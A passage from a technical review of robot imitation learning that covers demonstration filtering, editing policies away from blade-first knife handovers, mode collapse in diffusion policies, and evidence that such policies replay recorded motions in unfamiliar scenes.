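The filter also has to catch nearly every blade-first handover. If it removes 36 of the 40, then 4 of the remaining 44 demonstrations are still blade-first. A policy that imitated those data perfectly would present the blade 9 percent of the time.

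### Automatic filters look for poor demonstrations

Wang and colleagues could filter cleanly because they had labelled the mode of every demonstration. Most datasets lack such labels, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes sorting robot demonstrations as still largely manual and expensive. Several recent methods try to automate it.

*SCIZOR* (2025) scores the quality of each recorded sample and drops suboptimal or redundant ones. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks whole demonstrations and discards a chosen fraction from the bottom. The baselines in its experiments include ranking by path length and by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Quality over Quantity* uses influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects the network's predictions on separate validation examples. This method filtered out poor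 demonstrations, such as failed attempts, and policies trained on the remaining data performed significantly better.

In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) deal more directly with whole strategies. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it, and train a classifier to distinguish its successful rollouts from its failures. They then use the classifier to filter the original demonstrations and train a new policy on those that remain. The new policies' success rates were 15 to 35 percentage points higher. Chen and colleagues note that people can find it difficult to spot an unreliable strategy in a recording, which is a reason to use the robot's own results to identify it.

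These filtering methods would probably keep the blade-first handovers, because they are designed to remove demonstrations that make a robot worse at its task. A short, smooth handover ranks well on path length and jerk whichever end of the knife is in front. A classifier of successful rollouts is also not trained to reject blade-first handovers if success means that the knife reached the person. Someone could mark blade-first rollouts as failures before training the classifier, or use only handle-first handovers as validation examples for the influence functions. Either change might make the filter remove the blade-first demonstrations, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

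### Editing a trained policy

Wang and colleagues' method, Mode Redirection (MoRE), changes a policy that has already learned the unwanted mode. It takes fewer than 500 training steps and leaves the policy running at its original speed.

The researchers train a small classifier on recordings labelled by mode to recognise the mode from the policy's upcoming actions. For a diffusion policy, they add noise to a recorded action chunk and have the policy estimate the clean chunk. The classifier receives this estimate and the observation, and outputs a probability for each mode. For π0.5, it receives an average of the network's internal activations, a list of 2,048 numbers.

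The researchers then freeze the classifier and adjust the policy's weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted, uncommitted}}\big[-\log p_S\big]$$

The retain loss, on the left, is the ordinary imitation loss on recordings of acceptable modes only. It keeps the policy good at the handle-first handover. The redirect loss, on the right, uses moments from unwanted recordings, and $p_S$ is the total probability that the classifier assigns to the set *S* of acceptable modes. If the classifier assigns the handle-first mode a probability of 0.6 at such a moment, the redirect loss is about 0.51, and at 0.95 it is about 0.05. Training therefore changes the policy's output until the classifier classifies it as handle-first. The constant γ, either 0.002 or 0.005, sets the weight of the redirect loss.

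The redirect loss applies only to moments before the robot has committed to a mode. While the gripper is still approaching the knife, both handovers are possible. Once the blade points at the person, forcing a handle-first movement is more likely to spoil the motion than to change the handover. The method treats a moment as uncommitted if the classifier gives the recording's true mode a probability below 0.5. With two modes, a moment from a blade-first recording is therefore used only if the classifier rates handle-first as more likely.

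Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With the retain loss alone, which amounts to a short period of extra training on good demonstrations, the four-legged robot completed every run but took the requested side in only 49 percent, about the same as before the edit. With the redirect loss alone, success fell to 27 percent and completion to 53 percent. On Push-Wall, redirecting every moment in the unwanted recordings lowered success from 80.7 to 72.7 percent. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 worked about as well as 0.5.

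### How well the edit worked

The paper's main result is an average gain of 44 percentage points in deployment success. In the abstract, this is given as the average over all eight tasks, but it covers only the four simulated tasks in the table, where average success rose from 39.6 to 83.9 percent. Retraining on filtered data gave an average success rate of 87.6 percent.

Most of the gap between editing and retraining comes from the four-legged robot. The original policy finished every run but used the wrong side in half of them. After the edit, it almost never used the wrong side, but about 15 percent of runs ended without reaching the goal. For one of the two sides, completion fell to 74 percent. The edit had replaced some misaligned completions with complete task failures, while the retrained policies had neither problem.

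Results also varied between targets within the same task. On Push-Pillars, the edited policy succeeded in 96 percent of runs for one route and 51 percent for another. For a third, it finished almost every run but still took an unwanted route 28 percent of the time.

Two other methods did worse when starting from the same policies. Contrastive preference learning, which updates a policy from sets of preferred and rejected recordings, reached an average success rate of about 65 percent, but on Push-Wall it lowered the completion rate from 74 to 53 percent. Du and Song's guidance method, with its default settings, raised Push-Wall success to 70 percent but had almost no effect on Push-T or the four-legged robot. It also took more than eight times as long to compute an action.

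The edit removed less of the unwanted behaviour from π0.5. It raised success on Push-Wall from 41 to 72 percent, while retraining raised it to 82 percent. One Push-Pillars test resembles a safety rule because it forbids one route and allows the other three. The original policy took the forbidden route in 20.5 percent of runs on average, the edited policy in 10.5 percent and the retrained policy in 1 percent. A reduction like the edit's would be useful for a dangerous behaviour, but people nearby would still be exposed to it in about a tenth of runs.

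### The knife results

In the real-robot knife task, the robot had to place a knife at one of two locations, a hand on the left or a box on the right. The edited diffusion policy succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the target was the hand and 15 of 20 when it was the box. It never completed a run at the wrong location, so the other eight runs were complete task failures.

Editing worked less well for the handover itself. Over 20 runs, the edited π0.5 policy presented the handle 12 times, presented the blade 3 times, and failed to complete the handover 5 times. That is a completion rate of 75 percent and, with handle-first as the only acceptable mode, a success rate of 60 percent. One in five completed handovers was still blade-first, the behaviour the edit was meant to remove. With so few runs, the true rate of blade-first handovers could be from about 3 to 38 percent of attempts.

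Wang and colleagues also edited the policy towards presenting the blade. The edited policy presented the blade 16 times and the handle 3 times, and failed once. The method moves a policy towards whichever mode someone selects, so it could also make a robot more dangerous. The blade-first version completed more handovers, 19 compared with 15. This may be chance, but if presenting the blade is easier for the robot, a filter that keeps whatever succeeds most often would tend to favour blade-first handovers.

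The bottle task had the best results, with the edited policies succeeding in 9 or 10 of 10 runs for every target. When the target was the right side, they placed the bottle there in all 10 runs, although the original policy had apparently done so only about once in 20. The edit can therefore bring out a behaviour mode that the original policy almost never showed.

A person checking an edit has to watch the robot, because the classifier's score can be misleading. Development notes published with the project's model files, *Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, describe early edits of a knife-passing policy built on π0.5. In one set, the classifier's score for the target mode rose to 0.998, but the predicted movements shifted by at most 7 percent of the distance between the left and right demonstrations. The editing had probably changed the internal activations that the classifier read without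 changing the movements that the rest of the network produced from them. The paper tested different versions, but its π0.5 edits also rely on a classifier that reads internal activations.

### Someone has to know which modes are bad

Wang and colleagues call MoRE a mode-control method "rather than a certified safety layer". It needs recordings with reliable mode labels and a classifier that can recognise a mode before the robot commits to it. They leave noisier labels, longer tasks and automatic mode discovery to future work.

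The edit does not strictly require the original demonstrations. On Push-T, the researchers ran the unedited policy, labelled 100 of its rollouts as left or right, and used those for the edit instead. Average success rose from 48 to 88 percent, compared with 98 percent when they edited with demonstrations. After the rollout-based edit, success was 98 percent for the right and 78 percent for the left.

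Collecting rollouts of a knife handover means letting the robot present the blade, presumably to a stand-in for a person, until there are enough examples to label. Rare behaviours may not appear at all. If a policy does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 rollouts will contain no example of it.

Labels also cover only the differences that someone thought to record. Suppose some of the handle-first operators swung the knife past the other person's face while handing it over. Those recordings would be labelled acceptable, and the retain loss would train the policy to keep the swing. Retraining on the filtered data would also preserve it.

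## A block pushed only one way round: behaviours present in the data but lost in training

The cup and knife policies reproduced both of the behaviours their operators had demonstrated. But training can drop a demonstrated behaviour almost completely, which researchers call mode collapse. A robot left with only one behaviour fails if something blocks that behaviour, and misbehaves on nearly every run if the behaviour is the wrong one.

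*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* used the Push-T task to test for mode collapse under conditions that should have prevented it. The T-shaped block started half a turn from its target orientation, so the robot could rotate it clockwise or anticlockwise equally well. The researchers had 206 demonstrations and paired each with its mirror image in every training batch. They report a 43.1 to 56.9 percent split between directions, presumably before mirroring. They trained ten policies that differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the network's initial weights, and ran each policy 50 times.

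Each of the ten policies came to favour one direction, using it in 97.6 percent of rollouts on average, and eight never used the other. The favoured direction varied with the seed, so the task itself did not make one direction easier. A test of task completion would have missed the collapse to one direction, because the block still ended up covering about 95 percent of the target area.

The same thing happened on other tasks. In two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, either arm could go first, but the policies used one order about 96 percent of the time. Two further tasks had four equally good solutions each, and in both, one solution never appeared. The researchers also trained a humanoid robot to put a banana on a plate and a can in a bin, using 80 teleoperated demonstrations per task, half with each arm. In each task, the robot used the same arm in every run. They trained only one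 policy per task, so the humanoid results cannot show whether the favoured arm would change with the seed.

### Why training might lose a direction

The researchers first tested whether the denoising procedure caused the problem by replacing the trained network with an analytical denoiser, a formula that computes the best possible noise estimate directly from the recorded action chunks. With the same sampling steps, it produced both directions about equally often. From 256 samples of starting noise, it reached 174 different recorded chunks, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average. The sampling procedure can therefore preserve both directions, and the problem lies in what the network learned.

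A two-action example shows what the network has to learn. Suppose the only recorded actions are +1 (clockwise) and −1 (anticlockwise), in equal numbers. The computer picks one, adds noise of standard deviation σ, and gives the network the result *x*. The guess with the smallest mean squared error is the average of +1 and −1, weighted by how likely each was to produce *x*:

$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} - e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma^2}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

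As in the earlier obstacle example, the best guess moves away from the middle as the noise fades. For *x* = 0.2, it rises from 0.20 at σ = 1 to 0.98 at σ = 0.3. The slope of the curve at *x* = 0 is 1/σ², so it rises from 1 to about 11 over the same range. The network has to learn this increasingly sharp switch and place it exactly at zero.

Ordinary diffusion training draws the noise for each action chunk independently. Similar noisy inputs can then come from either direction, and the researchers argue that this makes the switch hard to learn from limited data. If the network responds too weakly to *x*, even a small bias can send almost every sample the same way. For example, at σ = 1 and *x* = −1, the correct guess is −0.76. A network that responds at 5.6 percent of the correct strength, with a bias of +0.1, would output about +0.06. Denoising would then pull the sample towards the positive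 side, and later steps could carry it to +1 instead of −1.

The bias in this example is invented, but the 5.6 percent comes from the experiment. The researchers varied the noisy input along the line between the average clockwise and average anticlockwise chunk, and measured how much the output changed. The change was 4.29 for the analytical denoiser and 0.24 for the trained policies, which gives the 5.6 percent. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a network that had lost one direction for some other reason would also respond weakly.

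### Matching noise to actions

To test the explanation, the researchers changed how training pairs noise with actions. For each batch, the computer draws as many noise samples as there are action chunks. It then assigns one noise sample to each chunk so that the total distance between them is as small as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert \tilde{a}_i - \varepsilon_{\pi(i)} \rVert$$

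Here $\tilde{a}_i$ is a rescaled action chunk and π assigns noise samples to chunks. In the two-action example, +1 would get mostly positive noise and −1 mostly negative noise. The noisy value *x* would then rarely fall between the two actions, so the network's input would seldom be ambiguous. The method needs no labels for the direction of each demonstration, and it leaves the network and the sampling procedure unchanged.

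On Push-T, noise matching raised the share of the less-used direction from 2.4 to 35 percent without reducing coverage. The network's response to the noisy input rose from 0.24 to 1.93. The missing solutions also reappeared in both four-solution tasks, and the humanoid used each arm in half of its runs. Since only the pairing had changed, these results are good evidence that independent pairing contributes to the collapse. But the Push-T figure is an average over ten policies, and its standard error of 7.6 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between policies, so some probably still favoured one direction strongly.

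Recovering a lost behaviour can increase complete task failures. In a task of rotating an object with a QR code, success fell from 86.7 to 73.3 percent, which corresponds to 6 failures in 45 runs before matching and 12 in 45 after. Eight of those 12 failures occurred in the two solutions that the ordinary policies had rarely or never used. The solution that had been missing succeeded in only 2 of 5 attempts. In a shoe-placing task, success fell from 100 to 93.3 percent. The humanoid's success rates fell from 75 to 60 percent and from 100 to 90 percent, but each policy had only 20 runs, so these differences of three runs and two runs could be chance.

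The timing of the change also matters, because ordinary training loses behaviours gradually. On Push-T, noise matching worked best when it began after 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Matching from the start balanced the directions about as well but lowered coverage to 90 percent. Waiting until epoch 100 kept coverage high but left 77 percent of rollouts in the dominant direction.

### Do generative policies need several modes?

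Pan and colleagues also found policies with only one mode, in a study of why generative policies succeed. They tested flow policies on three simulated tasks, generating many actions from a single observation and changing only the starting noise. They chose observations where several actions seemed reasonable. In Push-T, the robot was on the block's axis of symmetry. In Kitchen, where a robot arm has several household jobs to do, it could start with any of them. In Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion, the robot was at a point where human operators had paused for varying lengths of time. In each case the sampled actions formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

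As on Push-T, averaging 64 sampled actions did little harm on the other two tasks. Success fell from 99 to 97 percent in Kitchen and from 80 to 76 percent in Tool-Hang.

Pan and colleagues also removed the variety from the training data. They ran a trained flow policy with its starting noise fixed at zero, so that it always produced the same action from the same observation, and recorded its behaviour as new demonstrations. Flow policies trained on the original human demonstrations had succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for regression policies. With the new demonstrations, the rates were 72 and 64 percent. Removing the variety therefore reduced the flow policy's advantage from 20 to 8 percentage points. Handling varied demonstrations may explain part of the original advantage, but it can't explain all of it.

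To find out what else helps, they built a policy that makes a guess and then refines it once. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \pi_\theta(o, 0, 0) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(o,\; 0.9a + 0.1z,\; 0.9) - a \rVert^2\Big]$$

In the first term, the network predicts the demonstrated action *a* from the observation *o* alone. In the second, it also receives a version of *a* mixed with random noise *z*, and has to recover *a*. When the policy runs, it makes a first guess, multiplies it by 0.9 and feeds it back in without adding noise. It therefore always gives the same action for the same observation, so it cannot represent two routes from one observation.

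This policy performed about as well as the flow policies. Adding noise in training without the second step gave no improvement over regression, and using two steps without noise was worse than regression. Pan and colleagues therefore credit the combination of training noise and supervised steps. They found that policies with both features produce actions closer to those of the demonstrators when the robot is slightly off course, but they do not have a theory of why.

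### Changing the starting position or the noise

A robot's behaviour can vary from run to run even when the policy's noise does not select the behaviour. Pan and colleagues recorded the order in which the robot completed its tasks in 1,000 Kitchen runs for each of several policies. Regression policies, which have no randomness, produced about as many different orders as flow policies, so the variety must have come from differences in what the robot observed.

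Variety across ordinary test runs is therefore weak evidence that a policy can produce several behaviours from the same observation. The near-even split between left and right in Wang and colleagues' unedited Push-T policy could reflect different starting positions, as could the mixture of handle and rim grips in the cup experiment. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to hold the observation fixed and change only the noise.

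Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, did this in a controlled simulation. They argue that ordinary recordings almost never contain two different actions for exactly the same observation, because a person takes one action at each moment and no later recording repeats that camera image exactly. A network can fit such data perfectly by learning one action per image, even if the person would sometimes have done something else.

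They built an artificial task with 16-number observations and four separate ranges of valid actions, or modes, for every observation. Each training set contained 1,000 recorded actions: one for each of 1,000 observations, ten for each of 100, or 100 for each of ten. With one action per observation, the diffusion policy learned a single mode at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten barely increased the number of modes it reached. With ten actions per observation it produced several modes, and with 100 it divided its samples almost evenly among all four.

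The policy with one action per observation also did poorly outside its training data. At 58 percent of new observations, fewer than 15 of its 1,000 samples were valid. This happened at under 1 percent of new observations for the other two policies, which also produced invalid actions but nearly always produced some valid ones to choose from.

More data also solved the problem. With 100,000 recorded actions, the policy trained on only one action per observation reproduced the four modes as well as the others did, because it could generalise from neighbouring observations. Pan and colleagues likewise found that generative policies learn both modes when the data contain both actions at the same state. They attribute the single clusters on robot benchmarks to having few demonstrations for such complex observations.

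Another possible explanation is the sampling method. *Consistency Policy* (2024) found that policies with deterministic sampling, which adds no fresh noise between steps, tended to favour one side of the Push-T block. It suggests that the original diffusion policy's variety came from this noise. But Chia and colleagues sampled with fresh noise and still got one mode from one action per observation, so fresh noise alone is not enough.

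Their results also limit the noise-pairing explanation, because they show that independent pairing does not always cause collapse. They paired noise with actions independently, as is usual, and their policies still learned all four modes once the data showed several actions per observation. Sparse data may not explain the Push-T collapse either, because the analytical denoiser had at least 174 recorded chunks at the test observation. If the demonstrations shared that observation, the network had plenty of examples of both directions and still lost one. The two experiments differ in task, network and length of training, and nobody has yet shown why their results differ.

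### Policies that keep several routes

Other experiments confirm that generative policies can reproduce many modes when the data clearly contain them. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes. The policy received one image at the start and generated the whole 60-step path from it, so later observations could not determine the route. Generative policies covered nearly all the routes, but a regression policy averaged them and failed every time. *MARS Policy* (2026) also describes a flow policy that recovers several paths from different noise samples, while a deterministic policy tends to produce only one.

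Keeping many routes can itself cause complete task failures. If a sampler adds no noise after the start, its action is a continuous function of the starting noise, so some noise values must lead to motions between the routes. Suppose the routes are at −1 and +1, an obstacle fills the space from −0.5 to +0.5, and the starting noise is a single number with standard deviation 1. About 20 percent of samples hit the obstacle if the action changes by 2 for each unit of noise around the midpoint, and about 2 percent do if it changes by 20.

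Datres and colleagues measured this trade-off in a flow policy. On the tasks with two and four routes, the policy succeeded in 99 to 100 percent of runs, and the path changed sharply as the noise moved from one route's region to another's. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the policy kept nearly all the routes but often produced motions that belonged to none of them, and it succeeded in only 47 and 41 percent of runs. The path changed more gradually with the noise on these tasks, and about half of the noise values they checked between routes gave invalid paths.

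The same researchers grouped the actions recorded at similar observations to estimate how many modes common robot datasets contain. Push-T averaged only 1.07 modes per observation for short action sequences and 1.005 for longer ones. This supports Pan and colleagues' view that popular benchmarks rarely test whether a policy can represent several modes. But the average would also be 1.07 if the robot had two options in 7 percent of recorded moments and one in the rest, and the robot's choice in those few moments could determine which way the block turns.

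A test on a real surgical robot had more varied data. The robot could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, and longer action sequences had an estimated 2.27 modes. Regression averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Losing a mode in training did much less harm to task completion. One policy that lost a mode still succeeded in 85 percent of runs, because the grasp it kept was valid.

### When the remaining route is blocked

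Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noise to Control*, tested policies in environments that ruled out most or all of the demonstrated solutions. They trained the policies on several ways of doing each task, then added barriers or removed handles. In two changed scenes per task, only one demonstrated solution remained possible, and in a third, none did. They gave every method one successful demonstration in the changed scene and compared how well each adapted.

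For the standard diffusion policy, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and searched for starting noise that would reproduce the new demonstration. Their own method, Parameterized Diffusion Policy (PDP), gives the policy an additional input, a short numerical code describing the movement, so the policy doesn't have to rely on noise to tell one route from another. During training, a second network computes this code from each complete demonstration and gives similar movements similar codes. In a changed scene, the researchers find the code that best fits the new demonstration.

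The table gives success rates in percent for four simulated tasks. The two figures under "One solution left" are for the two scenes of that kind.

| Task | Policy | Original scene | One solution left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | Standard | 88.3 | 100.0 / 88.3 | 40.0 |
| | PDP | 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Place a block | Standard | 60.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 |
| | PDP | 97.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 | 86.7 |
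| Take meat off a grill | Standard | 52.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 |
| | PDP | 73.3 | 84.2 / 86.7 | 91.7 |
| Pick up a cup | Standard | 15.8 | 7.5 / 0.8 | 15.8 |
| | PDP | 90.0 | 95.8 / 85.0 | 82.5 |

In the block and grill tasks, the standard policy completed more than half of its runs in the original scenes but none when only one solution remained, even though its training data contained that solution. The cup results are less informative because the standard policy rarely succeeded even in the original scenes.

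These failures do not prove that training erased the remaining solution. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the search, because small changes in the starting noise can cause large, unpredictable changes in the movement. It may also be that no starting noise led to the right movement, as in the Push-T policies that never used one direction. Sampling many actions from the unadapted policy in the original scene would help distinguish these explanations. PDP's success does show that the demonstrations contained enough information to learn the solutions.

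Zhang and colleagues used a real robot arm to record six ways of opening a drawer, with 15 teleoperated demonstrations of each. The standard policy and PDP both succeeded in all five trials in the original scene. In the two changed scenes that left only one of these ways possible, the standard policy succeeded in three of five trials and one of five. In the changed scene that left none possible, it succeeded in two of five. PDP succeeded in all 15 trials across the changed scenes, against 6 for the standard policy. Five trials per scene are too few for precise rates, but the overall difference is unlikely to be chance.

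PDP still needs someone to demonstrate a solution after the scene changes. A robot working alone would have to notice that its usual route is blocked and then find another.

### When the remaining behaviour is unwanted

*Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) describes a robot always doing a task the same way as "acceptable as long as it is successful". That is reasonable if every demonstrated behaviour is acceptable and nothing blocks the one the robot uses. Mode collapse could improve safety if a policy trained on both blade-first and handle-first knife handovers happened to keep only the handle-first version.

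The Push-T results suggest that chance would determine which handover a policy keeps. Suppose a manufacturer trains ten policies on an even mix of handle-first and blade-first handovers, and they collapse as strongly as the Push-T policies did. If chance does determine the outcome, about five would present the blade almost every time and the rest almost never would, but the average over all ten would still be about 50 percent handle-first. Retraining on the same demonstrations with a different seed could turn a safe policy into a dangerous one, so a safety test of the old policy would be little evidence that the new one is safe.

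A strongly collapsed policy is easy to test, because a few runs from the same starting position usually show which behaviour it produces most often. It is harder to correct by choosing among its samples, because they may not include the acceptable behaviour. Eight of the ten Push-T policies used only one direction in 50 runs, and the probability of the other direction could have been close to zero.

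Recording several actions from the same state gives the policy a wider range of actions to learn. Chia and colleagues tested this in a simulated truck-unloading task, where a robot could pick up boxes in different orders and with different grasps. At about a tenth of the time steps, they recorded ten alternative actions from the planning program that provided the demonstrations. In one scene they show, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten from an ordinary policy all approached the same one. Selecting the best of ten samples from the policy trained with alternatives also worked much better than selecting the best of 100 from the ordinary one.

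Collecting these data took about 30 times as much computing. A planning program can also generate repeated plans without moving anything, while a person steering a robot changes the scene with every attempt. A simulator can reset the scene exactly between attempts, but on a real table someone would have to put the cup back in the same place each time, and the camera image would still not be identical.

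## A policy shown a picture of a cat: replayed demonstrations in unfamiliar scenes

In a real kitchen, a cup will usually stand somewhere no demonstrator put it. He et al. argue that a diffusion policy then behaves like a lookup table, matching the current camera images to the most similar training images and replaying the actions recorded with them. They trained a policy to grasp a cup and tested it in increasingly unfamiliar scenes, including some where a photograph of a cat or a dog replaced one camera's image.

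### Thirty cups and a gap in the middle

The policy learned from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. The places were evenly spaced across the workspace, except for a square in the middle that the researchers marked with tape and left empty. Because no place was repeated, variety in the robot's motion could not come from an operator having grasped the cup in several ways at the same place. The demonstrator wore reflective markers on the palm and fingers, and the robot arm copied the hand's movements through a motion-capture system. The policy received images from a fixed camera and from one on the wrist.

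The policy grasped the cup every time it was in a training position. When the researchers put the cup between those positions, the arm closely followed the demonstration for one of the four surrounding positions. A policy that had learned how a reach depends on the cup's location should blend the motions for the neighbouring positions.

Next, they moved the cup slowly across the empty square from one training position to another. If the policy generalised, they expected it to blend motions again and to do worst in the middle, far from any demonstration. They also moved the cup gradually out of the fixed camera's view, which should have made a generalising policy steadily worse. In both tests, the policy kept producing motions that nearly matched a recorded one.

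In the distractor tests, the researchers kept the cup in a training position and changed the rest of the scene. They added objects such as a hammer, altered the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with the cat or the dog. The arm followed a recorded motion in these tests too. The researchers had expected a policy that generalises to get worse as the distractions grew, and to move erratically when shown the animal pictures.

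He and colleagues report that the policy fell back on one or two recorded motions when shown unfamiliar images. But if the cup stayed in the same place throughout the distractor tests, repeatedly selecting the same demonstration could also have been correct. The policy selected the right demonstration in five of the seven altered scenes they compared. The wrist camera may still have shown where the cup was.

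### Scoring how closely a motion repeats a recording

To measure replay, He and colleagues compare each motion with all the recorded ones. Let $d_1$ be the average distance from the new motion to the nearest recorded motion, and $d_{12}$ the distance between the two nearest recorded motions. The similarity score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{d_1}{d_{12}}$$

Suppose the two nearest recorded motions are 10 centimetres apart on average. An exact replay has $d_1$ = 0 and scores 1. A motion halfway between the two has $d_1$ = 5 and scores 0.5. A motion 30 centimetres from the nearest recording scores −2, so erratic behaviour would produce a low or negative score. An equal blend of four motions would score about 0.3 if those motions were spaced like the corners of a square.

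The policy's scores stayed close to 1, even with distractors. The score measures how well the policy recalls its demonstrations, not whether the motion was any good, so a robot that perfectly repeats a reach towards an empty part of the table also scores 1.

### Confident, smooth and wrong

Replay can produce a complete task failure that looks competent until the last moment. If the training positions form a grid with 10-centimetre spacing, a cup in the middle of four of them is about 7 centimetres from each. A robot that replays one of those four demonstrations will close its gripper on air or knock the cup over on the way. Its motion will still be smooth, because the demonstrator's motion was smooth. The denoising procedure has no step that slows or stops the arm when the images are unfamiliar.

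The policy has a chance to recover each time it predicts a new action chunk. As the gripper approaches the object, the wrist camera records a new view, which may match a more suitable demonstration. A policy that only replays chunks can therefore combine parts of several demonstrations and react when someone moves the object. This works only if the demonstrations include a situation close to the robot's current one.

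He et al. consider memorisation beneficial when data are scarce. Thirty widely spaced demonstrations contain little information about how the motion should change between them, but each recorded motion is known to have worked in the scene where it was recorded. They illustrate this with networks trained to generate points on the outline of a star. A network of about 9.5 million parameters mostly reproduced the training points when trained on 20 of them, and reproduced the whole outline when trained on 100,000. A tiny network trained on the same 20 points produced erratic results. In similar tests with other shapes, the large network did more than memorise, also filling in short gaps where the training points were dense.

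### Building the lookup table explicitly

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, an actual lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). An image network converts each observation into a short list of numbers. They trained this network to give similar lists to two altered copies of the same recorded moment and different lists to different moments. ALT stores the list for every moment in the demonstrations. At runtime, it finds the stored list closest to the current observation's list, and the robot executes the actions recorded from that moment.

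ALT and the diffusion policy both grasped the cup in every training position. ALT chose its actions in about 0.009 seconds and its model occupied 45.5 megabytes, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and occupied 5.3 gigabytes. A simpler table that compared images pixel by pixel also identified the right demonstration each time but completed only 63 percent of its runs. Copying is therefore enough for the cup task when the cup is in a familiar place. This does not prove that the diffusion policy copies, because a policy that had learned a general rule would also succeed there.

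The table can also flag unfamiliar images, as runtime monitors do. If an image's similarity to the closest stored moment falls below a threshold, the robot switches to a safe fallback behaviour. With a threshold of 0.75, one version flagged two of the seven altered scenes and selected the right demonstration in the other five. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged all seven, so the robot would have stopped in five scenes it could probably have handled.

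The cup was in a training position in all seven scenes, so these results do not show whether ALT would flag a cup in a new place, where replay is most likely to fail. A photograph of a cat changes the whole image, while moving a cup by 7 centimetres changes only a small part of it.

### Other policies trained on the same cups

The original evidence came from one real task and a small dataset with one demonstration per position. In a later workshop version, He and colleagues added two simulated benchmarks, where the diffusion policy's motions also closely resembled the recorded ones. The 2026 conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three kinds of policy trained on the same data.

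The diffusion policy again replayed demonstrations and was surprisingly robust to unfamiliar images. ACT, which Zhao and colleagues introduced with their low-cost arms, blended neighbouring motions but did badly in unfamiliar scenes. So the small dataset alone does not make a policy replay demonstrations, and a policy that blends motions can still fail. GR00T, a large pretrained policy, blended motions and was also robust, although He and colleagues describe its behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of blending and memorisation. Pretraining may not prevent memorisation, since *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such models' scores of above 90 percent on a popular benchmark largely to rote memorisation.

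### Why diffusion training favours copying

The analytical denoiser from the Push-T mode collapse experiment, a formula with the lowest possible training loss, can only generate recorded actions. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, built a robot policy from a modified version of the formula. It estimates the clean action as a weighted average of the recorded action chunks $a_i$, with weights

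$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - g\,a_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Here *x* is the noisy action, σ is the noise level and *g* is a scaling factor that depends on σ. The current observation is *z*, and $z_i$ is the observation recorded with chunk *i*. A chunk gets a large weight if both its actions and its observation are close to the current ones, and *h* determines how quickly the weight falls as $z_i$ gets further from *z*.

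Suppose the cup is at 0 centimetres in one demonstration, at 10 in another, and at 4 in a new scene. If *h* is 1 centimetre, the observation term weights the nearer demonstration about 22,000 times as heavily as the other, so the policy replays it. If *h* is 5 centimetres, the split is about 60 to 40. Each final sample still copies one demonstration rather than blending the two, because the action term selects a single recording as the noise fades. About 60 percent of samples copy the nearer demonstration, and the rest copy the other.

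Mishra and Manchester therefore average the formula over small random shifts of the noisy action, which allows the policy to blend recordings. Similarly, trained networks generalise because they fit the formula imperfectly and tend towards smooth functions. The formula-based policy replays recordings where the data are sparse and blends them where several observations are similar. Preparing it on Push-T data took half a second, whereas training a neural diffusion policy took more than four hours. Both policies got stuck in a loop when the block was in the top-left quarter of the simulated screen, which suggests that the demonstrations caused the problem rather than the network.

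### Tasks where simple lookup fails

Pan and colleagues tested the lookup explanation on Tool-Hang, the precise insertion task. Their nearest-neighbour policy found the five recorded states closest to the current one and averaged their actions, giving closer states more weight. Its highest success rate was 12 percent, with chunks of 16 actions, and it never succeeded with single actions. Depending on the network architecture, the best flow policies succeeded 68 to 86 percent of the time and the best regression policies 40 to 68 percent.

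Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup table might explain success on easier tasks, such as Can, a simulated task where a robot moves a can into a bin. Mishra and Manchester's results are evidence against this. The results table gives their success rates in percent, alongside published results for trained diffusion policies. All of these policies received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images.

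| Policy | Can | Square | Transport | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded action | 2 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| Formula-based diffusion | 29 | 80 | 59 | 20 |
| Trained diffusion, convolutional network | 96 | 93 | 82 | 30 |
| Trained diffusion, transformer | 100 | 89 | 84 | 87 |

Copying the nearest action almost always failed, even on Can. Mishra and Manchester suspect that Can was hard for their own policy because the can's starting position varies more than in the other tasks. But weighting and smoothing the recorded actions brought success to 80 percent on Square, where the robot fits a nut over a peg, so much of a trained policy's performance on that task could come from combining recorded actions well.

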